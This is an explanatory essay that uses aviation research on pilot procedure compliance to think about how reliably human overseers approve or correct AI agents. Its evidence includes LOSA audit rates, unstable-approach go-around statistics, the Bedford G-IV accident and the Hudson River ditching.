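# Designing for operators who do not always follow procedure: what aviation offers human oversight of AI

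## Pilots, procedures and automatic flight

Airline pilots work from standard operating procedures, the written sequences of actions that an airline expects its crews to carry out in normal flight, after a malfunction and in an emergency. Because every crew follows the same procedures, two pilots who met an hour before departure can each predict what the other will do next. Aircraft designers also rely on these procedures. A warning or a backup control protects people only when a pilot acts on it, so the argument that an aircraft is safe usually includes an assumption about what the pilot will do.

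Regulations sometimes assume that pilots will respond as they should. Under the US rule on autopilots and related systems, such a system must not take the aircraft dangerously off its path, even when it malfunctions, if the pilot "begins corrective action within a reasonable period of time". *AC 25.1329-1B* (2006), non-binding guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, reprints this condition. Pilots usually do act in time, but the FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017) opens by acknowledging that accidents and incidents continue to happen because crews fail to follow procedures, particularly in critical phases of flight.

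People who deploy AI systems now rely on a similar arrangement. A software agent asks to delete files or send a payment and waits for a person to approve, or it works on its own while a person watches and can correct or stop it. This is called human oversight, and the person is the overseer. Some laws require it. It protects people only if the overseer notices a bad action, judges it correctly and steps in, as reliably on the five-hundredth request as on the first. Aviation is a useful comparison because it has spent decades working on the same problem with trained professionals.

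### Who does what on the flight deck

At any moment, one pilot is the pilot flying, who controls the aircraft's path, and the other is the pilot monitoring. The pilot monitoring watches the path, the aircraft's systems and the other pilot, speaks up when something departs from the plan, and takes over if speaking up fails. The captain and the first officer can each hold either role. Airlines used to call the monitoring pilot the "pilot not flying". The FAA preferred the current name in *AC 120-71A* (2003) because the old one left out monitoring, the part of the job that matters.

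Under the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), the pilot flying is always the one controlling the aircraft, whether the automatic systems are on or off. If that pilot has to attend to something distracting, they should first hand over control aloud, and the other pilot should accept it aloud.

Under the same guidance, the pilot monitoring intervenes in steps. If the aircraft is above its proper descent path to the runway, for example, the pilot monitoring calls "one dot high", referring to a mark on the instrument's scale. The pilot flying answers "correcting" and brings the aircraft back to the path. If two calls in a row get no response, the pilot monitoring announces "I have control, going around", takes the controls and climbs away for another attempt. The airline sets the exact conditions. A silent pilot may be absorbed in something else or ill without looking it, and with the two-call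 rule the pilot monitoring does not have to work out which before acting.

Pilots commonly configure the aircraft from memory, in a practised pattern, and then use a checklist to recheck the most critical items. On most checklists, one pilot reads out an item (the "challenge") and the other verifies it and responds. The FAA wants the response to state the actual setting, because a pilot can say "set" or "checked" without having looked. For the automatic brakes before takeoff, the response is "RTO", the position for a rejected takeoff. A checklist also needs a clear trigger, such as reaching a given point before the runway. If the procedure asks for it at some time during taxi, the crew may rush it or never start it. If an interruption leaves the crew unsure of their place, they should restart that part of the checklist.

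Callouts are short standard phrases that tell the other pilot something they might have missed: a drift off the path, a change in what the automation is doing, or that the speaker is about to look down, so the other pilot should not. They also take attention. One airline required an announcement to passengers as the aircraft climbed or descended through 10,000 feet. It dropped the requirement after finding that the announcement took one pilot away from other work just when new altitude instructions and radio frequency changes were likely.

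### What the automation controls

The autopilot moves the aircraft's control surfaces to control pitch (nose up or down) and roll (bank to either side), which lets it hold a heading, an altitude or a rate of climb. The autothrottle sets engine thrust. The flight management computer stores the flight plan, uses data such as winds and aircraft weight to work out a route and a profile of altitudes and speeds, and supplies the targets that the autopilot and autothrottle follow. According to MITRE (2010), a US research organisation, the computer calculates the planned climb or descent and issues commands to the autopilot and autothrottle. If the pilot prefers to fly by hand, a flight director shows the commands on the display and the pilot follows them.

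Pilots can instruct the aircraft at two levels. *Automatic Flight*, a guide for air traffic controllers on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, calls them strategic and tactical. At the strategic level, the crew programs the flight management computer and lets the aircraft fly the whole profile. At the tactical level, they dial a heading, speed or altitude into a flight deck panel, as they might when a controller asks for an immediate turn. They can mix the two levels and switch off parts of the system separately.

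The automation's mode determines how it uses a number the pilot enters. In vertical speed mode, for example, the system holds the rate of climb the pilot has selected. Near the top of the aircraft's altitude range, full thrust may not sustain both that climb and the target airspeed. The system then keeps the climb and lets the airspeed fall, possibly to an unsafe value. In a mode that controls speed with pitch, the nose would come down and the aircraft would climb more slowly. Neither mode is faulty, but the pilot has to know which target the system will give up, even though the US rule reprinted by the FAA requires manufacturers to provide some means of keeping the aircraft within its safe speed range.

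The crew learns the current mode from the flight mode annunciator, a strip of labels on the pilots' displays. *Automatic Flight* warns against relying on a lit button on the panel instead, since the light can mean that a mode is armed but not yet engaged. A pilot who presses the button, sees the light and looks away may be wrong about what the aircraft is going to do. Pilots can also miss an autopilot disconnection, because the missing label is easy to overlook and the aircraft may continue along its path for a while with neither the pilots nor the autopilot controlling it. Many airlines therefore require a callout at every mode change. Some of them have found that crews drop these callouts when busy, and now ask only for those that concern an unexpected change or a critical phase of flight. Pilots call it an automation surprise when the system does something they did not expect or fails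 to do what they did expect.

### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

A deviation is any departure from procedure, whatever its cause. The usual scheme for classifying the causes comes from the psychologist James Reason. *Error Management (OGHFA BN)*, a briefing note for airline safety and training managers, applies it to the cockpit.

A slip is an action that does not go as planned, as when a pilot means to move the landing gear lever but moves the flap lever instead. (Flaps are panels that extend from the wing to give more lift at low speed.) A lapse is a failure of memory. The briefing note describes a captain who decides to inspect a repair during the walk around the aircraft, falls into the usual routine, and remembers the repair only when back in the cockpit.

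In a mistake, the plan is wrong, though the pilot may execute it perfectly. A crew that underestimates the tailwind and so starts its descent too late will arrive above the proper path however carefully it flies. A violation, which aviation also calls intentional noncompliance, is a deliberate departure from procedure. For example, an airline might require crews to abandon any approach that is still too fast at a certain height, and a crew that knows this might continue because it judges that it can land anyway. The pilots do not intend harm, and they usually believe the situation will stay under control.

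The scheme builds on a distinction between levels of performance made by Jens Rasmussen, a Danish control engineer. At the skill-based level, a person runs a practised routine with little conscious attention, and most slips and lapses occur there. At the rule-based level, the person recognises a familiar kind of situation and applies a learned solution. At the knowledge-based level, the person has no learned solution and must reason from an understanding of the system, often under time pressure. For example, the crew of a DC-10 that lost all hydraulic power near Sioux City in 1989 had to learn in the air how to steer with engine thrust alone. Mistakes belong to the rule-based and knowledge-based levels. Violations can occur at any of the three levels, and range from habitual shortcuts that a pilot hardly notices any more to rare, serious departures from procedure.

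The type of error determines what will help. A flap lever shaped like a flap helps with slips, but telling a pilot to be careful does almost nothing, and more training does little because the routine runs without attention. Pilots also tend to notice their slips because they see the wrong thing happen. Mistakes are harder to detect. The Flight Safety Foundation, an international non-profit, notes in a discussion of Reason's work that it is often unclear what the ideal plan would have been, and that people can dispute a mistake even after finding it. The pilot also believes the plan is right and interprets each new sign accordingly. A pilot who violates a procedure knows that something is out of the ordinary, but usually counts on everything else being normal, including the other pilot's conduct.

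### Threats, errors and undesired states

Reason's categories describe what went wrong in one person's thinking or actions. Many airlines also use threat and error management to describe a whole flight, including the weather and the people outside the cockpit. Its developers built it for a programme in which observers ride along on ordinary flights, and the FAA's *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006) defines its terms.

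A threat is an event or error that occurs outside the crew's influence, makes the flight more complex, and requires their attention to maintain the safety margin. An error is an action or omission by the crew that departs from what they or their airline intended or expected. An undesired aircraft state is a position, condition or attitude that results from the crew's actions and clearly reduces the safety margin.

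Suppose a thunderstorm lies across the arrival route and the controller assigns a new route late. Both are threats. The crew is busy programming the new route and forgets to start the descent, which is an error. The aircraft nears the runway too high and too fast, which is an undesired state. The crew can still go around and lose only time and fuel, or they can continue the approach and make another error. At each stage the scheme records who, if anyone, detected the problem and what followed. An error counts as mismanaged only if it leads to another error or to an undesired state.

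These definitions sort events by where they arise relative to the cockpit, so the same wrong altitude is a threat if it came from the controller and an error if it came from the crew. "Error" is also broader here than in Reason's usage. A pilot who knowingly skips a required callout departs from what the airline expects, so the omission counts as an error, just as a forgotten callout does. Anyone who compares error counts from different sources has to check which meaning applies.

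The crew uses countermeasures throughout the flight. They discuss how to handle the thunderstorm before they reach it, cross-check each other while they fly, and revise the plan when conditions change. Equipment provides other countermeasures, such as warnings that the ground is too close.

### Layers of defence

Reason (2000), in *Human error*, objected to explaining accidents by the failings of individuals. He argued that the best people often make the worst errors, and that the same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people. A manager who replaces the pilot without changing the circumstances should therefore expect similar errors. Reason looked instead at the system's defences, which he pictured as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. An accident happens only when holes in every slice line up. Larouzee (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, traces how the model developed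 over about ten years, with direct influence from John Wreathall.

Forgetting to set the flaps before takeoff shows how the layers work. Setting them should be part of the pilot's practised routine. If the pilot skips that step, the checklist should catch the omission, and the other pilot hears the checklist response. If both pilots miss it, an alarm sounds when the crew advances the throttles. If the alarm has failed, a light aircraft on a long runway with no obstacles ahead may still take off safely. The consequences of the same lapse depend almost entirely on these safeguards and conditions.

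The Swiss cheese model makes a system look safer than it is if the reader assumes the slices are independent. An interruption during taxi can make the pilot forget the flaps and the crew lose their place in the checklist, so one cause opens holes in two slices. *Altitude deviations*, an analysis of pilots' own incident reports, describes pilots and machines as each holding part of the information about an assigned altitude and processing it in parallel, so that a discrepancy can expose an error. But someone has to make the comparison, and a distracted crew may not.

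### Preventing an error or tolerating it

A designer can try to make an error impossible, or can accept that it will occur and limit what it does.

Automatic engine start prevents pilots from mistiming the fuel. In a manual start, the pilot has to turn the fuel on and off at the right moments, and bad timing can damage the engine. On engines with full digital control, a computer times each step instead of the pilot, monitors the engine and shuts it down if anything abnormal occurs. This works because an engine start runs much the same way every day, and the designer can specify the correct sequence in advance. Few flight-deck tasks are that predictable, and *Error Management (OGHFA BN)* accordingly describes outright prevention as possible only in specific cases.

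Automatic flap retraction is an example of error tolerance, which means that a system stays safe, or can be brought back to safety, after an operator errs. If a crew forgets to retract the flaps after takeoff, the aircraft will approach the speed at which air loads could damage them. A warning sounds, and on some aircraft the flaps then retract automatically, which prevents damage even though the crew has made an error.

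The flap device works whether the crew forgot the lever, was busy with a radio call, or left the flaps out on purpose. Prevention usually has to anticipate the particular error, whereas tolerance only has to anticipate the dangerous condition that follows. Tolerance is therefore more promising wherever operators sometimes choose not to follow procedure. However, a system that acts without the pilot's command can also act at the wrong moment. Someone also has to decide how late a response the aircraft must survive, and how often. That decision depends on what crews do on ordinary flights that no one is investigating.

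## How often pilots depart from procedure

Accident investigations cannot show how often pilots deviate from procedure, because they leave out the flights on which crews deviated and landed safely. In *Strengthen Procedural Compliance* (2015), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) counted more than a dozen airline or charter accidents in ten years that involved procedures, training or compliance. That count is hard to interpret without knowing how often crews deviate on ordinary flights. If crews deliberately deviated on half of all flights, about half of crashed flights would include a deliberate deviation even if deviating did no harm.

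### Observers, recorders and voluntary reports

In a Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), a trained observer sits in the cockpit's spare seat on a regular flight and notes the threats the crew meets, the errors it makes and the outcome of each. The method began in 1994, when University of Texas researchers helped Delta Air Lines find out whether pilots applied its new crew coordination training on the job. In 1996, Continental Airlines ran the first audit that recorded threats and errors.

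Pilots who fear that an observer will report them may give what the FAA calls an "angel" performance. *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)* (Klinect, Murray and colleagues, 2003) describes the safeguards against this. Observers do not record names, dates or flight numbers. A crew can refuse an observer without giving a reason, and management and the pilots' association agree in writing that nobody will use the results for discipline. Most observers are pilots from the same airline. A panel of airline staff checks every recorded error against the manuals and corrects mistakes, such as a missed callout recorded as an error when no procedure required the callout.

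An audit covers only a sample of flights, at airlines that asked for one. The FAA suggests observing at least 50 flights for each aircraft fleet over one to three months, and repeating the audit after three years. Flight data recordings are continuous, so they also cover flights with no observer present to influence the crew. Airlines usually search them for exceedances, which are moments when speed, descent rate or some other value went outside a set limit. The recordings do not show whether a pilot read a checklist or recited it from memory. Helmreich, Klinect and Wilhelm (1999) pointed out in *Models of threat, error, and CRM in flight operations* that such data reliably show what happened but not why.

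Voluntary reports help explain why pilots depart from procedure, since pilots describe events in their own words. But pilots can only report what they noticed, and they have little reason to report a skipped checklist that had no consequences. An analyst also cannot work out a rate of deviation from the reports alone, because an airline that receives more reports may have more deviations or pilots who trust it more.

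### What LOSA observers have recorded

*Defensive Flying for Pilots* (Merritt and Klinect, 2006) summarised data on 4,532 flights from 25 audits between 2002 and 2006. Observers recorded 13,675 errors, about three per flight, and saw at least one error on about 80 percent of flights. About a quarter of the errors were mismanaged, and about a third of flights had an undesired aircraft state.

Procedural errors, such as omitted callouts and checklist items, were the most common but not the most consequential. They made up half of all errors but less than a quarter of the mismanaged ones. Three-quarters of the mismanaged errors involved handling the aircraft, which includes flying by hand and entering settings into the automation.

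By 2013 the archive held more than 20,000 observations from more than 70 airlines. *Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013) reports a conference talk on the archive by James Klinect, head of the LOSA Collaborative, the company that collects the data. Observers recorded at least one intentional noncompliance error on 49 percent of flights. Frequent examples were omitting altitude callouts, doing checklists from memory, and performing taxi duties while the aircraft was still on the runway.

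Some departures were less trivial. On one Boeing 777 approach, a controller told the crew to hold 160 knots. The captain told the first officer to ignore the instruction so that the aircraft would be stable by 1,500 feet, and the crew set 126 knots. The first officer offered to set 160, but the captain refused and never told the controller. A controller who assigns a speed may be using it to space the aircraft behind, so other people were relying on a speed the crew had decided to ignore.

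Observers cannot ask pilots what they intended, and Klinect acknowledged that the classification is imperfect. Some crews announce that they are about to break a procedure. In other cases the observer infers intent from repetition. If a crew misses the same level-off call four or five times in one phase of flight, for example, the observer records a single intentional error. The 49 percent therefore probably includes some crews that were just forgetful. It also leaves out crews that deliberately skipped something once and kept quiet, and crews that behaved better than usual because someone was watching.

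In *What Intentional Non-Compliance Tells Us About System Safety*, Cord and Powell found a similar rate at Air Mobility Command, the transport and refuelling arm of the US Air Force. They analysed 700 observations made there between 2019 and 2023. Forty percent of flights had at least one intentional noncompliance error, most often involving checklists or which pilot should be doing what. Only 10 percent of flights had one that the crew mismanaged, and these mismanaged errors rarely led to an undesired state. Cord and Powell's definition differs slightly from Klinect's, however. They describe an error as mismanaged when the crew fails to recognise or correct it, while Klinect goes by the outcome alone.

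Accidents are far rarer than deviations from procedure. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 1.32 accidents per million flights in 2025. Suppose that crews still deviate deliberately on about half of flights, and that every accident happened on one of them. The accident rate on those flights would still be below three per million. Pilots who take a shortcut will almost never see it end in an accident, so their own experience gives them little reason to stop.

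### Landing from an unstable approach

A count of all deviations mixes dropped callouts with much more important decisions, such as whether to abandon an unstable approach. LOSA observers call an approach stable if the aircraft stays close to its path, descends no faster than 1,000 feet per minute, and flies between 5 knots below and 10 knots above its target speed. It must stay within these limits for the last 1,000 feet of descent in cloud or poor visibility, or the last 500 feet in clear conditions. Airline policies generally require a crew outside such limits to go around.

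Crews hardly ever abandon an unstable approach, though procedure calls for it. In *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report for the Flight Safety Foundation, Blajev and Curtis (2017) report that 3.5 to 4 percent of approaches are unstable and that crews continue to land in 95 to 97 percent of those cases. In the LOSA audits from 2002 to 2006, 5 percent of flights had an unstable approach, and crews abandoned 5 percent of those. By 2013 the figures in the LOSA archive were 4 percent and 3 percent. The LOSA results are not fully independent support, because Blajev and Curtis took their figures from earlier work, some of it based on LOSA.

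Flight data are a better check on how many approaches are unstable. The *ALG JSAIT Final Report*, by a US government and industry team, combined aircraft recordings with weather data and controllers' reports and found that 97 percent of approaches in US airspace were stable. Observers' reports and flight recordings therefore give nearly the same rate, although the airlines and the exact criteria differ. If crews flew much more carefully with an observer aboard, observers should have seen noticeably fewer unstable approaches than the recordings showed.

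AeroSafety World's *Normalization of Deviance* (2015) reports a United Airlines instructor's calculation for a hypothetical airline with 1,800 flights a day. If only 3 percent of its approaches were unstable, its crews would fly 54 unstable approaches a day and continue to land on about 52 of them, or 19,000 a year. In the LOSA archive, 87 percent of unstable approaches ended in an uneventful landing, and in another 10 percent the aircraft touched down long, short or well off the centreline.

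Blajev and Curtis's estimate of how many accidents better compliance would prevent looks too high. They suggest that a decision to go around could prevent 54 percent of all accidents. To get this figure, they multiply the 65 percent of accidents that happen during approach and landing by 83 percent, which is the share of runway excursions (in which an aircraft leaves the runway) that a go-around would have avoided. But excursions were only 33 percent of accidents in the data they cite, so applying the 83 percent to excursions alone gives about 27 percent of all accidents. They also cite an analysis which found that a go-around could have prevented more than 80 percent of all approach and landing accidents. That would support the higher estimate, though they call the studies "somewhat subjective".

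Both figures cover more than the rule on unstable approaches. Just over half of the landing excursions followed a stable approach and went wrong only during the landing, so a crew could have obeyed that rule and still left the runway. Go-arounds also carry risk. Pilots reported a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's limits, in about one in ten. Still, crews break the safety rule on unstable approaches nearly every time it applies.

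### The Bedford accident and skipped control checks

On 31 May 2014, a Gulfstream G-IV business jet ran off the end of the runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, and all seven people aboard died. The pilots had left on the gust lock, which holds the control surfaces still while the aircraft is parked. They had also skipped the flight control check, which would have revealed the lock because it involves moving each control through its full range before takeoff. NTSB's *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff Gulfstream Aerospace Corporation G-IV, N121JM* reports that they had made no complete check before 98 percent of the aircraft's previous 175 takeoffs.

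The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Lack Of Pre-Takeoff Control Checks* (2015) reports that the crew made two complete checks and 16 partial ones in 176 recorded takeoffs, including the last. Seven of the first ten takeoffs had at least a partial check, and both complete checks came within the first 14. Only two takeoffs from the 48th to the 108th had any check. The crew seems to have gradually lost the habit over months in which nothing went wrong.

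The missing check was only one of the causes of the accident. A mechanical interlock should have kept the throttle levers from moving more than 6 degrees with the gust lock on, but in tests on nine other G-IVs the levers could move three to four times that far. The pilot in command felt the levers stop short and engaged the autothrottle instead of abandoning the takeoff. After he realised the controls were locked, the crew still had about 11 seconds in which they could have stopped on the pavement. They took about 10 seconds to brake and another 4 to reduce power.

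The NTSB asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA), a US trade body, to find out whether other crews also skipped the check. NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) covers 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft from 2013 to 2015. The analysts counted a control surface as checked only if it moved all the way in both directions, with an allowance for sensor accuracy. Crews made an incomplete check before 15.62 percent of flights and no valid check before 2.03 percent, so just under 18 percent did not comply.

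The Bedford crew skipped the check far more often than other crews, making none before about 90 percent of its recorded takeoffs, against 2 percent in the survey. The survey probably understates the problem, because only about 1 percent of business aircraft operators had a programme to monitor flight data, and those operators are likely to be more careful than the rest. However, some of the "partial" checks may have been real attempts in which a pilot stopped slightly short of full travel. Flying magazine noted that nobody could ask the crews because the data were anonymous.

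The survey also offers a rough test of whether a fatal accident changes pilots' behaviour. The share of flights with no check fell from an average of 2.80 percent before the Bedford accident to 1.47 percent after it. Part of that fall may be unrelated to the accident, because the earlier average includes an unusually bad month, January 2013, at 6.29 percent. Incomplete checks did not become significantly rarer. In the last three months of 2015, just after the final accident report, the overall rate of missed or incomplete checks was 17.58 percent, almost exactly the average for the whole period.

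### Why the rates differ

In their bachelor's thesis at Lund University, *When Not Following Procedures Is a Safer Way*, Ankersø and Nielsen (2025) surveyed 39 European commercial pilots about the past year. Nearly 43 percent, or about 17 pilots, said they had deviated from standard operating procedures occasionally or frequently. About five of those 17 gave safety as their main reason.

| What the rate measures | Method | Rate | Source |
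|---|---|---|---|
| Airline flights with any crew error | Observers | about 80% | Merritt and Klinect |
| Airline flights with intentional noncompliance | Observers | 49% | Werfelman |
| Military transport flights with intentional noncompliance | Observers | 40% | Cord and Powell |
| Business flights without a complete control check | Flight data | 17.66% | NBAA |
| Unstable approaches that crews continue to landing | Earlier studies, including LOSA | 95–97% | Blajev and Curtis |
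| Pilots who say they deviated at least occasionally in a year | Survey | nearly 43% | Ankersø and Nielsen |

The 43 percent figure for pilots is much lower than the 49 percent figure for flights implies. If about half of flights include an intentional deviation, nearly every pilot who flies several times a week should take part in one within a year. Some of the Lund pilots may have answered that they deviate rarely, which the 43 percent leaves out. Others may not think of a checklist done from memory as a deviation. Ankersø and Nielsen found signs of underreporting, which they attributed to fear of reprisal or to shortcuts that had come to seem normal. Surveys are therefore a weak way to measure how often pilots deviate, though they can help explain why.

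The LOSA rates are high partly because each flight gives the crew dozens of chances to deviate, and a flight counts if they deviate once. The control check survey covers a single action, so its 17.66 percent may reflect a worse habit than the 49 percent LOSA rate. An airline that requires more callouts will also record more missed callouts from equally careful crews. Merritt and Klinect warn that a high rate of noncompliance often means an airline has written too many procedures. Similarly, the FAA suggests that if 5 percent of crews make the same callout error, the problem may be those crews, but if 50 percent make it, the problem is probably the callout itself.

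Pilots have no general compliance rate, because compliance varies widely between procedures. Crews omit part of the control check on about one flight in six, and disregard the rule on unstable approaches nearly every time it applies. A designer who wants to know whether pilots will respond to a warning therefore needs to know how often they take that specific action when the situation calls for it.

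### Do deviations lead to further errors?

Klinect reported that intentionally noncompliant crews were two to three times as likely to make other, unintentional errors or to mismanage threats. Flights with no intentional noncompliance averaged 2.1 unintentional errors, compared with 3.9 on flights with one such deviation and 7.5 on flights with two or more. Mismanaged threats, mismanaged errors and undesired aircraft states also became more common as intentional deviations increased. Difficult flights or weak crews could produce both the deviations and the errors, so these figures do not establish that the deviations cause the errors.

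Flight difficulty does not explain this gap well, because the average number of threats was about the same however many intentional deviations the observer recorded. A count does not measure severity, and one violent thunderstorm may be harder to handle than three minor delays, but severity would have to vary a great deal to produce a gap this large.

Weak crews are a more plausible explanation. Crews that observers rated poor or marginal at monitoring and cross-checking were twice as likely to have mismanaged errors and undesired states. The way observers classify errors may add to the effect. A repeated omission can count as intentional, so an inattentive crew is more likely to be labelled noncompliant as well as to make more ordinary errors. A strict observer will also record more noncompliance and more ordinary errors.

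A rough calculation suggests that direct consequences explain only a small part of the gap. According to Klinect, about 20 percent of intentional noncompliance errors are linked to a further error or an undesired state. If each of those produced one extra error, a single deviation would add about 0.2 errors to a flight. The difference between flights with no deviation and flights with one is 1.8 errors. Observers may miss some effects, as when a rushed checklist leaves a crew less aware of the aircraft's state an hour later, but those effects would have to be much larger than the visible ones to explain the rest.

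An experiment would give stronger evidence, and Continental came closest to one when it retrained its pilots after the 1996 audit. In a second audit in 2000, pilots used checklists better and flew 70 percent fewer approaches that failed the stability criteria. Compliance and flying improved together, but Continental had made major changes throughout the organisation, and there was no comparison group of pilots without them.

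Deviations have a clearer causal role in letting errors go uncorrected. At Bedford, the pilots forgot the gust lock, then skipped the control check that would have caught the mistake while the aircraft was still parked. Similarly, when one pilot omits an altitude callout, the other loses a prompt to notice that the aircraft has passed its assigned altitude. So deviations probably cause some of the mismanaged errors in the LOSA data, even if most of the additional errors come from the kind of crew that deviates.

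The correlation matters to a designer whichever explanation is right. Suppose that crews forget a lock on one flight in 1,000 and skip the check that would reveal it on 18 flights in 100. If the two are independent, both happen on 18 flights in 100,000. If the average rates are the same but crews that skip the check are three times as likely as other crews to forget the lock, both happen on about 40 flights in 100,000. A safety analysis that multiplies the average rates would then miss more than half of the dangerous flights.

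## Why pilots depart from procedure, and when it is safer to do so

In *On the Design of Flight-Deck Procedures*, Degani and Wiener (1994) asked why trained, well-motivated pilots knowingly depart from procedure. They rode in the cockpit on more than 200 flights at three large US airlines, interviewed managers and pilots, and sat in on meetings where the airlines designed or changed procedures. An earlier study of 93 accidents that wrote off a jet transport had listed deviation from basic procedures as the leading crew-related factor, at 33 percent. Degani and Wiener thought that label somewhat misleading because it doesn't show whether the procedure suited the conditions, or whether the way it was designed or taught led a responsible pilot to abandon it.

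### Causes in the pilot, the procedure and the airline

Some departures from procedure start with the pilot. When a first officer asked about a mandatory taxi procedure, the captain replied, "I just don't do that procedure." After years without a real emergency, pilots are tempted to relax, and some joke to relieve the monotony of standard phrases. The jokes are usually harmless, but when one pilot asked a controller for "federal aid to Saint Louis", meaning a routine clearance, the controller thought the aircraft was being hijacked, and police soon arrived.

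Other departures are caused by the procedure itself. When one pilot left the cockpit above 25,000 feet, the other had to put on an oxygen mask. The masks were uncomfortable and hard to put back in their containers, and Degani and Wiener repeatedly saw pilots ignore the rule. One first officer obeyed it without wearing the mask by asking air traffic control to let the aircraft level off at 25,000 feet until the captain returned, which burned extra fuel.

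Procedures can also conflict with each other. One airline's marketing department wanted captains at the cockpit door to say goodbye to first-class passengers. The first officer therefore had to do most of the shutdown checklist alone, although two pilots normally do it together and catch each other's omissions.

Time pressure makes a badly designed procedure harder to follow. A captain complained to NASA's voluntary Aviation Safety Reporting System about a new checklist whose last items came after the final flap setting, even when the approach was busy. After using it with 20 to 30 first officers, the captain estimated that crews completed all the checklists correctly only 30 to 40 percent of the time. They often missed the check that the landing gear was down, and when busy they went back to phrases from the old checklist.

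Interruptions cause unintentional departures from procedure. In *Obtaining Better Compliance with Standard Operating Procedures (SOPs)*, Robert Sumwalt describes a crew whose irrelevant conversation distracted them, so they did not set the flaps correctly or catch the error. The conversation was itself a deliberate deviation, because it broke a rule against unnecessary talk at critical times.

Pilots also tend to stay with a plan after conditions have changed. Continuing requires no new decision, whereas going around means reconfiguring the aircraft, talking to the controller and flying another approach. In an emergency, stress narrows attention and may make a crew less able to reconsider. Managers can also add to the pressure to continue. The NTSB found that one airline's failure to apply its attendance policy as written might have discouraged pilots from reporting that they were too tired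 to fly.

### How a shortcut becomes normal

A shortcut that causes no trouble may become the usual way of working. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (Dekker, 2003) draws on her work and others' to explain how it happens.

Organisations often write rules for the worst case, so on most days the rules require more than the work seems to need. The safety margin that a shortcut uses up is also harder to measure than punctuality or cost. After each uneventful flight, the latest practice becomes the new standard, so a crew that shortens a check slightly compares it with the last flight rather than with the manual. The Bedford crew's control checks seem to have gradually lapsed in this way.

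Eventually the people involved may not think they are deviating. They are doing what their colleagues do, and may see a quick workaround as a sign of skill. A memo telling them to follow procedure then has little effect, because they believe they already work properly. Supervisors who see only safe outcomes may believe this too.

### Strict compliance or skilled adaptation

Sumwalt, a former airline pilot who later chaired the NTSB, considers compliance a core defence against accidents. He cites an NTSB study of 37 airline accidents caused by crews, 29 of which involved procedural errors such as missed callouts or checklists, and a review of accidents worldwide by Khatwa and Helmreich, in which intentional noncompliance was a factor in 40 percent. He argues that management should make compliance a core value and insist on it.

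Sumwalt wants organisations to audit their procedures, drop those that do not work, explain the reasons for the rest and consult the people who use them. He cites BP's oil spill plan for the Deepwater Horizon rig, which had instructions for dealing with walruses, although none live in the Gulf of Mexico, where the rig was. He also blames organisations that ignore their own rules. One company's aircraft took off although a written report of a burning electrical smell had not been resolved, and the pilot later declared an emergency because of smoke in the cockpit.

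Sidney Dekker, a human factors researcher, disputes that safety comes mainly from following procedures. He points out that crews also deviate on flights that end safely, and that workers can halt an operation by following every rule to the letter, which is why "work to rule" is an effective form of strike. Following every procedure can be impractical for aircraft mechanics, who may have half an hour to prepare an aircraft with several faults, without the right parts. It can also be fatal. In the 1949 Mann Gulch wildfire in Montana, the firefighters who died had kept carrying their heavy tools, as their organisation required.

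Dekker therefore treats a procedure as a resource that people must fit to the situation. This view is common in resilience engineering, a school of safety research that studies how people keep systems working as conditions change. In *Employees*, Dekker calls people "a solution to harness rather than a problem to control".

On this view, a crew can fail by sticking to a procedure that no longer fits or by trying an adaptation that does not work. Pressure to comply makes the first failure more likely, because crews wait for stronger evidence before they adapt, and an emergency may not leave time for that. Giving crews more freedom without more skill makes the second more likely. Dekker wants organisations to study why practice differs from procedure and to train people in adapting, though he admits it is still unclear how to train this. One proposal is for airlines to decide in advance which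 tasks pilots should drop first when they are overloaded.

Some of the evidence on each side is weak. Khatwa and Helmreich's 40 percent figure does not by itself show that deviating is dangerous, because crews also deviate intentionally on about half of ordinary flights. Dekker cites naval aircraft carriers, which have a remarkable safety record although their crews write down little of how they work. But carrier crews live and train together for months, whereas airline pilots often fly with near-strangers and so depend much more on written procedure.

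Both men want organisations to fix bad procedures. They differ more on what a pilot should do when a procedure seems wrong mid-flight. The best answer depends partly on how often procedures really are wrong in that kind of situation. Suppose that a routine procedure is wrong for the situation once in 1,000 uses. Pilots recognise 90 percent of those cases, but also reject the procedure in 1 percent of the cases where it fits. In 100,000 uses, they would make 90 useful departures and 999 needless ones. If the procedure were wrong half the time, as might happen in a strange emergency, pilots with the same accuracy would make 90 useful departures for every needless one.

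This favours strict compliance for a takeoff checklist and more freedom in an emergency that nobody foresaw. The consequences of departing from procedure matter too. Eleven needless departures may be worth accepting if each does little harm and the one useful departure saves the aircraft.

### US Airways 1549

On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 hit a flock of large birds shortly after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214* gives the aircraft's peak altitude as about 3,060 feet. The captain landed it on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after the strike, and all 155 people aboard survived.

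After US Airways Flight 1549 struck a flock of birds, the captain called for the checklist for a failure of both engines. According to the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), this was the most applicable checklist available, but Airbus had designed it for a failure above 20,000 feet. The crew completed about a third of its three pages. The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart the engines because he did not know how badly the birds had damaged them. According to the accident findings, reprinted in the FAA's *US Airways Flight 1549 Accident Board Findings* (2025), the pilots could not have restored thrust.

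The crew did not have time to reach the instructions for landing on water. Airbus had added these to the engine checklist in 2005 so that pilots could use one checklist instead of several, but this also made the checklist longer. The combined version left out a step from the separate ditching checklist, to switch off the ground proximity warnings. During the descent, those warnings probably suppressed the low-speed warning while the captain was flying more slowly than he intended. The crew would not have reached the missing step even if the checklist had included it.

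One departure from the checklist did help. Right after the bird strike, the captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity, although that step came much later in the checklist. This kept the aircraft's electrical power on and preserved the software protections against a stall. The NTSB concluded that the crew would not have completed the step if they had followed the checklist in order.

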